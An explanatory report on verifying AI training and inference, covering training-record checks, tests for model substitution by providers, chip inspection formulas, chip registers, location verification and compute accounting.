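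How much this matters depends on the claim. Suppose the imaginary developer declares a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP but used more than 10^25. It would have to hide extra training equal to at least 11 per cent of the declared amount. If it spread this evenly over the run, no segment would look unusual, but the record of every segment would be false. Repeating a few segments at random should therefore expose it, provided the extra training changes the weights by more than the tolerance.

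The claim that all the data were licensed is much harder to check. A pirated book of 130,000 tokens would be about 0.0015 per cent of the text in the GPT-2 experiment, and a far smaller share of what a leading model trains on. Choi and colleagues say their method can't yet detect copyright violations or the small amounts of data needed to plant a hidden trigger.

The verifier would also see nearly everything the developer wants to keep secret, including its data, code and weights. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on isolated computers that both sides trust and giving the verifier only hashes outside those computers. Rival governments might struggle to agree on which computers to trust.

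The verifier also needs suitable chips, although these don't have to reproduce the training exactly. If even one segment is too much for the verifier to repeat, the developer could repeat it and save the weights more often. The verifier would then choose a shorter segment from the new record, and the two could repeat this process until the segment was small enough for the verifier to check.

### When the model produces its own training data

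In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers now rely heavily on this method, but Choi and colleagues wrote in 2023 that their protocol did not apply to it. The developer would have to hash a dataset that doesn't exist when training starts.

One version of the method handles data that arrive in large batches by having the developer calculate a new hash for each batch before training on it. This would suit a company that regularly adds newly collected documents. It is less suitable when the model generates the data, because a dishonest developer could influence what goes into each batch, for example by generating many answers and keeping the ones it wants.

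A developer could save every answer and score, and a verifier could then repeat the changes to the weights. This would show only that the saved answers and scores lead to the saved weights. The verifier would also have to check that the model at that point in training wrote those answers and that the declared scoring method produced those scores.

Nondeterminism makes the answers harder to regenerate. A tiny rounding difference can change which token the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that their method of controlling rounding might also help with repeated text generation, but their experiments covered only training on fixed datasets.

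## Checking which model a service is running

A customer who pays for a language model sees only the text it returns. The provider could send requests to a smaller model or add hidden instructions. It could also quantise the model, storing each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory and fewer chips. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, call these undisclosed changes model substitution.

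A provider may substitute a model without intending fraud, either by redirecting requests when one model is overloaded or through a software fault. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) describe a bug at Anthropic that stopped the service from choosing the most likely tokens and went unnoticed for weeks. Some replies to English questions contained Thai or Chinese characters. Whatever the cause, an audit of the original model then provides little information about the one that answers customers.

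### Comparing samples of text

Asking a model to identify itself is a poor test. Cai and colleagues found that models could usually name their family and developer, but gave reliable answers about their size or quantisation less than 5 per cent of the time. A hidden instruction could also make models from other companies claim to be Meta's Llama.

A language model usually picks each token at random, according to probabilities that it calculates, so the same prompt produces different answers and a single answer proves little. But an auditor with access to a genuine copy can collect many answers from both the copy and the service, then test whether they come from the same distribution. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared several ways of doing this. The best one counts the positions at which two answers have the same token:

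distance = agreement within the reference answers + agreement within the service's answers − 2 × agreement between the two sets.

Suppose the answers are one word long. The genuine model says "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, while the service says "yes" 90 per cent of the time and "no" otherwise. Two genuine answers agree with probability 0.5. Two of the service's answers agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A genuine answer and one from the service agree with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. The distance is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32. If the service also said "yes" half the time, the distance would be zero.

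The distance between small samples is rarely exactly zero, even when the two models are identical. To see how large the distance gets by chance, the auditor can pool the two sets of answers, split them at random into two groups many times, and calculate the distance for each split. A service fails if its distance is larger than about 95 per cent of these.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues used 25 prompts made from Wikipedia extracts, with an average of ten answers per prompt and at most 50 tokens per answer. The test detected quantised and watermarked models with a median success rate of 77.4 per cent. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. The test rarely detected a change from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It always detected a swap between two different models, except for swaps within the Llama family, which it detected about three times in four.

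The method compares each position separately, so it can miss differences in how words are combined. If the genuine model writes "black cat" or "white dog" equally often, and the service writes "black dog" or "white cat" equally often, each word still has the right frequency in its position and the distance is zero. Gao and colleagues accept this weakness because tests that can detect every difference need far more samples.

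In summer 2024, researchers tested 31 commercial services through which nine companies offered four of Meta's Llama models. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Eleven services differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

The test can't show why a service differs. Perplexity's answers seemed less varied than the original model's, which could come from a changed setting instead of changed weights. Percy Liang is also a co-founder of Together AI, one of the nine companies, and Together AI's services passed every test. Gao and colleagues say they told none of the companies about the research before publishing it.

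### What these tests miss

A dishonest provider can substitute another model for only some requests. Cai and colleagues mixed answers from a large Llama model with answers from an 8-bit version of it. When the 8-bit version wrote a fifth of the answers, the test flagged the mixture about as often as it would flag an honest service. On smaller models, the test succeeded less than 20 per cent of the time even when the quantised version wrote every answer. This is much worse than the median that Gao and colleagues reported for similar prompts, and Cai and colleagues don't explain the difference.

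Other tests that rely on text did no better at detecting quantisation. Classifiers could tell different companies' models apart with about 98 per cent accuracy, but their accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than chance, when comparing a model with its quantised version. Benchmark scores also barely changed, with one large Llama model scoring 78.2 per cent on a widely used set of multiple-choice questions and its 8-bit version scoring 77.8. A provider can also recognise well-known test questions and send only those to the genuine model.

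Tests can also wrongly flag honest services. Providers often don't publish the settings they choose, such as the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each token. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that an auditor who compares a service with a single reference setup will confuse these legitimate choices with substitution. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes a test designed to separate the two. The test flagged 78 per cent of real substitutions and 8 per cent of small temperature changes. But it also flagged 61 per cent of cases where the same model was using a different level of reasoning effort, so a flag from this test would be weak grounds for accusing a provider of substitution.

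Some providers also reveal the probability that the model assigned to each token. Cai and colleagues consider this the best evidence that software alone can provide, because small changes to the weights alter the probabilities even when the output text stays the same. However, many providers reveal few or none of these probabilities, and a dishonest provider could stop revealing them.

All these methods need a genuine reference for comparison. For closed models, whose weights are secret, an auditor can use the developer's official service. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) did this for "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to well-known models. One service's supposed GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini both gave answers that differed statistically from OpenAI's. According to the paper, passing the test does not certify a service as faithful, because the test covers only the sampled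 prompts.

If an auditor suspects the developer itself, there is no official service to use as a reference. The auditor could, without needing the weights, save a few hundred answers on the day of the audit, then repeat the prompts later and compare the answers. This might reveal a complete change of model, but not an occasional substitution or a developer that recognises the auditor's prompts.

### Repeating the computation

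A verifier that can run the genuine model can check a service by repeating some of its computations, rather than relying on statistics about text. The provider records each prompt and answer, along with the settings and random seed. The verifier picks some records at random, repeats the computation on hardware it trusts, and compares the results.

The check takes less computing time than generating the answer, because a verifier can feed the finished answer through the model all at once instead of producing it one token at a time. Karvonen and colleagues say this often processes three to five times as many tokens per second. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained partly on untrusted volunteers' computers, reports an advantage of up to 100 times for its own system.

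A service's answers won't exactly match those from the verifier's own copy of the model, because of the same rounding differences that affect repeated training runs. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to several commercial services and to their own copies of the same models, with random token selection switched off, and the answers never matched exactly. The verifier therefore needs a way to tell rounding differences from a real change to the model.

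### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the model's internal values

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares numbers from inside the model instead of words. Before a Llama model with 8 billion weights chooses a token, its last layer produces 4,096 numbers. Rounding mostly affects the small ones. In a test with 2,000 prompts, the rough size of the 128 largest numbers matched between two runs 99.5 per cent of the time, compared with 91.5 per cent for all 4,096.

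The provider therefore saves only the 128 largest numbers, and only once every 32 tokens. It encodes them as a polynomial so that it doesn't also have to save their positions. For example, the values 3 at position 1 and 5 at position 2 lie on the line 2x + 1, so the provider can save just the 2 and the 1. The verifier finds the positions from its own run and puts them into the formula to recover the values. For 128 numbers, the polynomial is longer and the arithmetic wraps around at a fixed limit, but the principle is the same. The record takes up 258 bytes per 32 tokens, while saving all the numbers would take 262 kilobytes.

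A chip stores each number in two parts, an exponent for its rough size and a mantissa for its digits. The verifier counts how many of the 128 exponents differ and rejects the record if more than 38 do. It also rejects the record if the mantissas differ too much on average. Ong and colleagues tried different chips, numbers of chips and software:

| What the provider did | Exponents that differed, out of 128 |
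|---|---|
| Ran the right model on different hardware or software | At most 28 |
| Added a hidden instruction, such as always praising tacos | At least 67 |
| Ran a different model | At least 125 |

The method made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues chose the limits after analysing some of the same results, which makes its performance less impressive. The gap between 28 and 67 is still wide, but they could distinguish 8-bit arithmetic from the usual 16-bit kind only by a small margin. They also expect slight fine-tuning and minor prompt changes to be hard to detect.

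A fingerprint shows that the genuine model processed a text, but not that the model wrote it. A provider could have a small model write the answer, run the large model over it once, and store a valid fingerprint. The provider could save money this way, because by Karvonen and colleagues' own figures, running the large model over a finished text can be several times more efficient than writing with it. They reply that the provider would still have to do the computation it wanted to avoid, but this is only partly true.

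### DiFR: checking each choice of token

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by also checking how the provider chose each token. In common software, the model gives every possible token a score, then the software adds random noise generated from the seed and picks the token with the highest total. A verifier with the same seed can generate the same noise.

Suppose the verifier calculates scores of 2.00 for "red" and 1.50 for "blue", and the seed adds noise of 0.10 and 0.55. The totals are 2.10 and 2.05, so the verifier expects "red". If the provider's answer has "blue", the gap is 0.05, small enough for rounding to explain. If it has "green", with a total of 0.90, the gap is 1.20, which rounding is unlikely to explain. The verifier caps very large gaps, averages over many tokens, and compares the result with averages from honest runs.

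With the same seed, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched exactly between an honest provider and the verifier, which leaves little room for cheating. Without the seed, a provider running a quantised model could adjust the temperature until its answers had the right average probability. In the experiments, this made a simpler test barely better than guessing, but the check that used the seed still worked.

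The seed method requires no data beyond the text, the seed and the settings. Karvonen and colleagues also designed their own fingerprint, which compresses the model's internal numbers into a few random combinations. It needs 25 to 75 per cent less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. They tested both methods on models with 8 to 30 billion weights and measured how many tokens it took to separate altered services from honest ones almost perfectly, while flagging at most 1 per cent of honest batches:

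| Change | Tokens needed with the seed | Tokens needed with fingerprints |
|---|---|---|
| Weights cut from 16 bits to 4 | About 300 | 2–4 |
| Stored intermediate values cut to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | About 4–20 |
| Wrong seed | 100–500 | Cannot detect |
| Temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 | A few thousand; missed on the largest model when the chips differed | Cannot detect |

Someone still has to decide which runs count as honest. On the largest model, results from one widely used software package differed from the reference about as much as results from cutting the stored values to 8 bits. Karvonen and colleagues left that package out of their main set of honest runs. A provider that used it in good faith might fail the check, so the two sides should agree on acceptable software beforehand.

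Occasional substitution is also hard to detect when the change is subtle. Suppose the verifier's limit flags 1 in 100 honest answers, and a provider substitutes a quantised model for 1 answer in 100. Among 300 answers, an honest provider would cause about three alarms and the dishonest one about six, a difference too small to tell them apart reliably. A completely different model would produce far larger gaps, so the verifier could set a much higher limit that honest answers would rarely exceed. Checking 300 answers would then catch a substitution rate of 1 in 100 about 95 per cent of the time.

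### Software that always gives the same answer

A tolerance is needed because the provider's and the verifier's results usually don't match exactly, even on the same type of chip. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) attributes this mainly to the changing load on the server, in a passage that Willison (2025) quotes. A chip that multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times gets the same result every time. But a server processes many customers' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the chip splits up its additions. In one test that Karvonen and colleagues cite, a large model gave 80 different answers to the same prompt in 1,000 attempts with random sampling switched off.

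The lab's remedy is to make the chip add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) built this into SGLang, a popular program for running language models. In 50 trials, normal settings produced up to 18 different answers to a prompt, and the new mode produced one.

The cost in speed depends heavily on the software and the workload:

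| Source | Reported cost or gain |
|---|---|
| LMSYS | 34 per cent slower on average, compared with 62 per cent for Thinking Machines Lab's version |
| *LLM-42* (2026) | 56 per cent fewer tokens per second for a whole batch of eleven requests when one of them had to be deterministic |
| *EigenAI* (2026) | About 1.8 per cent more delay, by its own measurements on Nvidia's Hopper chips |
| *CoRun* (2026) | 15 to 324 per cent more output than software that fixes the order for every batch size |

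*CoRun* gets its advantage by padding batches to controlled sizes, so the chip can keep using its ordinary fast routines. If results like this hold up, speed may soon no longer be a good reason to refuse.

Exact agreement is harder to achieve than the early announcements suggested. *Vosti* (2026) tested the deterministic modes of SGLang and another popular program, vLLM, while varying the batch size and other details of how the server handled requests, and found mismatches in both. This matters for verification because the provider writes an answer one token at a time, while the verifier processes it all at once. The verifier also needs the same type of chip and the same software as the provider, unless it uses a method like the one Srivastava and colleagues developed for training, which corrects for rounding differences between types of chip. Where neither option is practical, the verifier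 still needs to tolerate some mismatch.

### Who can hold the weights?

The methods ask for different things from the two sides:

| Method | What the verifier needs | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Comparing samples of text | Answers from a genuine copy, or from the same service at an earlier date | Nothing |
| Fingerprints (TOPLOC and DiFR's version) | The weights, full prompts and answers | Save a fingerprint with each answer |
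| Checking tokens with the seed (DiFR) | The weights, full prompts and answers, the seed and the settings | Disclose how it chooses tokens and let others set or see the seed |
| Exact comparison | All of the above for the seed method, plus matching chips and software | Use deterministic software |

Customers can already check some services that run open models, because they can download the weights. Karvonen and colleagues suggest turning off random token sampling, so that the customer doesn't need to know the random seed. A provider that cheats only on ordinary requests would pass this check.

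Every form of recomputation requires the model's weights, which an outside auditor or a foreign government would rarely get for a closed model. If the developer repeats the computation itself, the verifier has to trust the result the developer reports. Recomputation also requires the full prompts, which are hard to share because they contain customers' private data and the developer's hidden instructions.

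One compromise is to use a machine that both sides trust, as Choi and colleagues suggested for checking training records. The developer would load the weights, and the machine would check them against the hash published on the day of the audit. It would then regenerate a random sample of the recorded answers and release only a pass or a fail. The developer must be confident that nobody can extract the weights, and the verifier that the developer hasn't tampered with the machine. Amodo is building a pilot that uses DiFR in this kind of system.

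A zero-knowledge proof keeps the weights secret but takes far too much computation for routine use. Attested inference depends on the chipmaker's keys and on nobody tampering with the server. The advantage of using a separate machine instead is that the two sides can inspect it together, and it needs to handle only a small share of the traffic.

The forum post *a system overview for near term low trust ии compute* recommends starting with verified inference and relying on audits of finished models until methods for verifying training are ready. That order makes sense because checks on inference already work on real systems. But these checks cover only the answers in the provider's records. Customers can compare those records with their own copies of the conversations. When a company uses a model internally, for example to automate its research, no customer has a copy, so the verifier needs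 another way to find out what the chips were doing.

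## Inspecting AI chips to detect large training runs

When a company uses its AI chips internally, the chips themselves could keep a record of what they did. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system that uses such records to enforce rules on large training runs, either within a country or between rival governments. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained with about 6 × 10^23 FLOP.)

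Inspectors would examine chips to show that nobody has carried out a forbidden training run. Examining every chip would take too many inspectors, but a large run needs many chips, so a random sample will probably include at least one that was used in it, which is enough to expose the run.

### A record inside each chip

A large model's weights don't fit in one chip's memory, so developers divide them among many chips. During training, each chip holds an up-to-date piece of the model. Shavit's system uses those pieces as evidence:

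1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (the built-in software that controls it) briefly pauses the chip and copies its piece of the weights to the owner's storage. It hashes this snapshot and saves the hash where only the firmware can write.
2. The owner keeps a training transcript for each run. It regularly sends the verifier the hashes from its chips, along with hashes of the matching transcripts.
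3. Inspectors choose chips at random from a register. They check each chip's serial number, read its saved hashes and look for signs of tampering.
4. The owner loads the full transcript onto computers that both sides trust. These repeat parts of the training to check that it leads to the snapshot, then check whether the run broke the rules.

Snapshots have to be taken at random times, because an owner who knew when the next one was due could swap in harmless weights just beforehand. The owner also has to supply transcripts for small runs, because a piece of the weights doesn't show how large the run was. Shavit suggests starting every run from random weights generated from a short seed, to stop an owner from describing one long run as several short ones.

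Step 4 depends on an unsolved problem, since forged training records have passed proof-of-learning checks. A developer hiding a forbidden run also knows the true history, which could make forgery easier. But the verifier has an advantage because the owner must commit to a transcript before knowing which tests the verifier will use. The verifier can keep some tests secret, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does with some of its methods.

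Chips could report their hashes over a network, without any visits from inspectors. Shavit thought this might deter most owners, but not a state that can open its own chips and defeat their attestation. He argued that physical inspection should catch such a state, because most attacks on hardware damage the chip visibly. That now seems optimistic, because some of the recent attacks on secure servers used cheap devices that were attached to the server's memory and that an owner might be able to remove before an inspection. However, those attacks were on main processors, and an AI chip's memory is harder to reach.

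### How many chips to inspect

Shavit's formula gives the number of chips, s, that inspectors must examine in each monitoring period:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − x)] × Tₘ/T, where x = H/(a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)).

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| p | The chance of catching the run that the verifier wants |
| H | The size of the run, in FLOP |
| a | The FLOP that one chip can do in a day |
| T | The length of the run, in days |
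| C | The number of chips the owner has |
| f | The average number of snapshots per chip per day |
| Tₘ | The length of the monitoring period, in days |

The run needs at least H/(a × T) chips. Dividing this by C gives the chance that a randomly chosen chip took part. The expression 1 − e^(−f × Tₘ) is the chance that the chip saved at least one snapshot during the period. Multiplying the two gives x, the chance that inspecting one chip reveals the run. The chance that s inspections all miss it is (1 − x)^s, and the formula sets s so that this chance is at most 1 − p. The factor Tₘ/T reduces the number of inspections needed per period when a run lasts several periods, because inspectors then have several chances to catch it.

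Suppose a company with 100,000 H100 chips hides a training run as large as GPT-3's, which took 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP. An H100 can do about 10^15 FLOP per second, or 8.64 × 10^19 per day. Each chip saves a snapshot once every ten days on average, so f = 0.1. The run and the monitoring period both last 30 days, and the verifier wants a 90 per cent chance of detecting the run.

- The run needs 3.14 × 10^23 / (8.64 × 10^19 × 30) = 121 chips, or 0.121 per cent of the total.
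- The chance that a chip saved at least one snapshot is 1 − e^(−3) = 0.95.
- The chance that one inspection reveals the run is x = 0.00121 × 0.95 = 0.00115.
- The number of inspections is ln(0.1) / ln(1 − 0.00115), or about 2,000 a month.

That is 2 per cent of the company's chips every month. Larger runs are much easier to find because they use more chips:

| Run hidden among 100,000 H100s | FLOP | Chips needed for 30 days | Inspections a year, as published | Inspections a year, from the formula |
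|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.14 × 10^23 | 121 | 24,300 | 24,300 |
| Chinchilla | 5.76 × 10^23 | 222 | 13,300 | 13,300 |
| PaLM, a Google model | 2.56 × 10^24 | 988 | 2,980 | 2,970 |
| Chinchilla-280B (projected) | 9.9 × 10^24 | 3,819 | 771 | 758 |
| Chinchilla-1T (projected) | 1.27 × 10^26 | 48,997 | 60 | 45 |

The published figure for Chinchilla-1T is a third too high. Shavit seems to have replaced ln(1 − x) with −x, which is accurate when x is small, but here x is 0.47. The mistake is harmless because it only leads to extra inspections. Inspectors can't examine part of a chip, so in practice they would need to inspect four chips a month, or about 49 a year. The same approximation produces a meaningless entry in his table, which gives 7 inspections a year for catching a 30-day Chinchilla-280B run on 1,000 chips. That run could not finish in 30 days, since it would take 1,000 H100s 115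 days.

The owner gains little by using fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is less likely to find one of them, but inspectors have more time to look. Shavit calculates that making the run up to 100 times longer lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 per cent. Using more chips for a shorter time makes detection more likely, because the same number of snapshots is spread over more chips. Real training never uses a chip's full speed, so a run would need more chips than the formula assumes.

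The formula's promised chance of detection applies only to runs of at least 2H, where H is the legal limit. A snapshot from before a run crossed H doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could have stopped there. To catch the hypothetical developer at 10^25 FLOP, the verifier would have to set H at half that figure and inspect about twice as many chips.

### How many inspectors the world would need

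Several companies could each contribute a few chips to a forbidden run, perhaps on their government's orders. Suppose ten companies with 100,000 chips each share the GPT-3-sized run equally. If inspectors examine 2,000 chips at just one company, they have about a one in five chance of detecting the run. To get back to a 90 per cent chance, they would have to examine 2,000 chips at every company.

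For this reason, Shavit also considered treating all the world's AI chips as if they had one owner. He assumed ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of about 10^25 FLOP would then take 232,000 chip inspections a year. If one inspector can examine 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021.

The number of inspectors depends on the chips' total computing power, which in this estimate equals that of 30 million H100s. The same calculation for other totals gives:

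| World's AI chips, measured in H100s | Inspectors to catch runs of 10^25 FLOP | Inspectors to catch runs of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 77 | 8 |
| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 232 | 23 |
| 100 million | 773 | 77 |

Even the largest figure here is affordable for an international agency, but it covers only the people who examine chips, not those who check transcripts or run the trusted computers. Each inspector would also have to examine about four chips every working day, which is more realistic if owners bring the chips to a central site.

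The number of inspectors needed depends as much on the training compute threshold as on the number of chips. The EU's AI Act uses 10^25 FLOP to identify the models that need the most scrutiny, and Ansari cites a proposal to raise this to 10^26 because the largest training runs have grown quickly. The higher threshold would cut the number of inspectors by 90%. But better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computation, so a verifier worried about a particular capability would have to lower the threshold over time and inspect more chips.

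### What the inspections would miss

Shavit acknowledges that by 2023, chipmakers had already sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many without the necessary security features. Governments may not be able to add those features later, or even find the chips. Anyone who collected enough of them could train a model without leaving a record. The problem should shrink as old chips become relatively less powerful, but until then it limits how small a run inspectors can reliably detect.

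AI chips also do other work, such as climate modelling, and the firmware cannot easily distinguish these jobs from AI training. Some chips would therefore need an exemption, and inspectors could vouch only for the rest. Software can help identify training from signs such as power use and network traffic. Ansari reported 95 per cent accuracy for one such method, but nobody had systematically tested it against owners who disguise training as other work.

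The system doesn't cover small training runs, although someone could do serious harm by training a small model or fine-tuning a large one. Shavit accepts this limit partly on ethical grounds, because enforcing rules on small runs would mean monitoring people's personal computers. Inspections also can't undo a violation. Once a developer has trained a forbidden model, the developer can copy the weights undetected and run them on consumer chips.

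As with attestation, the verifier has to trust the chipmaker, which could build in a hidden way to switch off the snapshots. Shavit suggests publishing the designs of the chips' security components but does not solve the wider problem of sabotaged supply chains.

### Distributed training and inference

In distributed training, several data centres train one model together. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that a state could hide a large run this way, by splitting it across many sites with perhaps 5,000 chips each. A verifier that exempted small data centres might miss the whole run. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking the chips themselves instead of relying on finding secret data centres.

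Shavit's method still works fairly well when training is spread across many sites, because a snapshot is equally good evidence wherever the chip is. Inspectors would have to visit more places, though, and the register would have to include small owners. A greater danger is that distributed training might become practical on consumer chips, which the system doesn't cover. In 2023 their slow connections made this expensive. A consumer chip could then exchange 64 gigabytes per second with other chips, compared with 900 for an H100.

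Inference seems easier to check than training because the weights stay fixed. Inspectors could match a snapshot of a chip's weights to a model whose history they had already verified. But the snapshot can't show whether the chip's answers went to customers or into further training, since a chip that generates answers for reinforcement learning may hold the same weights as one serving customers.

Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips could have fast connections to each other but a very slow one to everything else. A token is only a few bytes, so the group could still answer customers. It could not easily join a large training run, because a full set of weight updates for a model with 100 billion weights is 200 gigabytes at 2 bytes per weight. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips but would not have to see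 any code. The limit wouldn't entirely prevent the group from generating answers for training a model elsewhere, but sending the group new weights would be slow.

The size of a training run may not be the right thing to limit. Scher and Thiergart say it is only sometimes a good proxy for risk, and they expect that future agreements may have to cover inference and the training that follows a model's main run.

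### Why inspectors need a register

Inspectors can't take a random sample of chips without a complete list of them. If a developer had 10,000 H100s that were not on the list, inspectors could examine every listed chip and find nothing wrong, while the unlisted chips could do 10^25 FLOP in twelve days.

Shavit would start the register of chips at the factories. In 2023, fewer than two dozen plants could make sufficiently advanced chips, so a group of governments could monitor the production lines and count the chips. They would then follow the chips through cutting, packaging and delivery, and record who bought each one. If any went missing, the last known holder would be responsible. Owners would report sales and breakages, and inspectors would check the register by asking to see chips with particular serial numbers.

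A register would be much harder to complete for chips already sold, especially in countries that obtain them illegally. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites an estimate that smugglers brought 100,000 restricted chips into China in one year, but the figure could be from tens of thousands to a million. If all 100,000 were H100s, together they could do 10^25 FLOP in 28 hours.

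### Locating a chip by signal delay

A location check could show whether a registered chip is still where its owner says it is, without waiting for an inspection. The chip could report its position from GPS, but satellite signals may not reach it inside a data centre, and researchers have built a device for about $200 that fakes them. In *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), Brass and Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy recommended measuring signal delays instead.

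A server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with its private key and sends it back, and the server measures how long this takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the chip's greatest possible distance in kilometres is

D = 200 × t,

where t is the one-way travel time in milliseconds. If the reply arrives after 6 milliseconds, the one-way time is 3 and the chip is at most 600 kilometres away. If the nearest restricted country is 1,000 kilometres from the server, the chip can't be there. Radio signals can travel at almost 300,000 kilometres per second, so a cautious verifier would use 300 instead of 200. That gives a limit of 900 kilometres, which still rules out the restricted country.

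The owner can delay the chip's reply but can't make it travel faster than light. A delay only makes the chip seem further away, so it doesn't clear the chip. Honest chips may also fail, because internet traffic often takes indirect routes. IAPS found that a signal took about 356 milliseconds to travel from Seoul to Shanghai and back, slightly longer than a round trip from Seoul to Bratislava, which is about nine times as far away. A delay of 356 milliseconds gives a limit of 35,600 kilometres, which doesn't rule out anywhere on Earth. With the stricter speed-of-light limit, more than half of honest chips might fail.

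The remedy is to put the servers that verify chip location close to the data centres. IAPS thought that a basic system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives a higher IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Either amount is small compared with the value of the chips. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that in March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people with conspiring to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips.

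Locating a chip precisely takes measurements from several servers and is easier to manipulate. In one experiment, researchers used false delays to shift a computer's apparent location by up to 1,000 kilometres, with a 74 per cent chance of escaping notice. An owner could also make a chip seem closer to some servers by renting a private fibre line, which is faster than the ordinary internet. IAPS therefore considers delay checks most useful for ruling out whole countries.

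All these checks work only if the private key is still inside the chip. An owner who extracted the key could put it in a small computer near the server and move the chip anywhere. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose recognising each chip by its hardware characteristics instead of a key. Their method re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

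### NVIDIA's software and the Chip Security Act

In December 2025, NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence, a service that monitors a customer's chips. The customer installs a program on its servers. The program sends data about the chips to NVIDIA and uses attestation to check their integrity. The data can indicate which country the chips are in. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA said it would require some overseas cloud companies to use the service so that the US Commerce Department could audit them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. NVIDIA also promised to check customers' sites after delivery. At the time, the service covered more than 100,000 chips, about 1 per cent of the ten million in Shavit's estimate.

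American lawmakers want to make such checks compulsory. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, is meant to stop exported AI chips from reaching China and other restricted countries. The Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes NVIDIA, opposed it in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, later said that NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him the company could meet these requirements. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) notes that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and did not respond to requests for confirmation. Foster's account is plausible, since IAPS had already judged software-based checks feasible and someone had demonstrated them on H100s.

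According to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, the bill would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. By early December 2026, congressional leaders had agreed to include the bill in the annual defence package, but it was not yet law. Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, so the bill had a good chance of passing.

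Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which gave the department up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose among several methods, including "periodic" audits at the buyer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that if audits follow a predictable schedule, owners could move chips beforehand. Shavit's formula has the same weakness because it works only if owners can't predict which chips inspectors will choose. The department could solve this by making the audits random.

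The bill would do little to help a foreign government check an American developer, because it covers only chips sent abroad. It also concerns only the location of chips, so a chip in an approved data centre could still take part in a secret training run. Detecting such a run would require either records from inside the chip or measurements from outside it.

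## Measuring data centres with attached devices

Devices outside the chip have two practical advantages over records kept inside it. Engineers can add them to chips that are already running, whereas a new security feature has to wait for new chips. A government that distrusts NVIDIA can also build the devices itself, although a device built by a rival government could leak the developer's secrets. Baker and colleagues point out that some versions would work even on insecure chips, though the strongest would need redesigned hardware around the chip.

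### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting means comparing the jobs a developer declares with everything its chips could have done. Suppose the imaginary developer has ten thousand H100s. Over 30 days they provide

10,000 × 24 × 30 = 7.2 million chip-hours.

The verifier checks the declared jobs and finds that they explain 6.9 million. At 10^15 operations per second, the other 300,000 chip-hours allow at most

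300,000 × 3,600 × 10^15 ≈ 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

That is enough for three training runs the size of GPT-3's, but only about a ninth of 10^25 FLOP, so the developer can't have hidden a whole 10^25 FLOP run that month. It could have barely exceeded the 10^25 limit if it had declared a run of 9 × 10^24 FLOP and secretly trained the same model further.

The gaps also add up. A developer that hid the same amount of computation every month and kept the weights in between would reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over nine months. The verifier therefore has to keep a running total or make sure that nothing carries over from one month to the next.

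It is harder to tell how long the declared jobs really took. Repeating part of a job can show that it gives the declared result, but not how many chip-hours the original used. If every job took only 80 per cent of the time the developer reported, another 1.4 million chip-hours, or about 5 × 10^24 FLOP, would be free for hidden work. To detect this, the verifier has to know how fast each job should run on those chips, which Baker and colleagues list as an open research problem.

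The forum post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests accounting for more than 95 per cent of computation. A developer could then secretly use at most 5 per cent of its chips' capacity to generate answers for reinforcement learning. The example above narrowly meets this standard, at 95.8 per cent.

### Power meters

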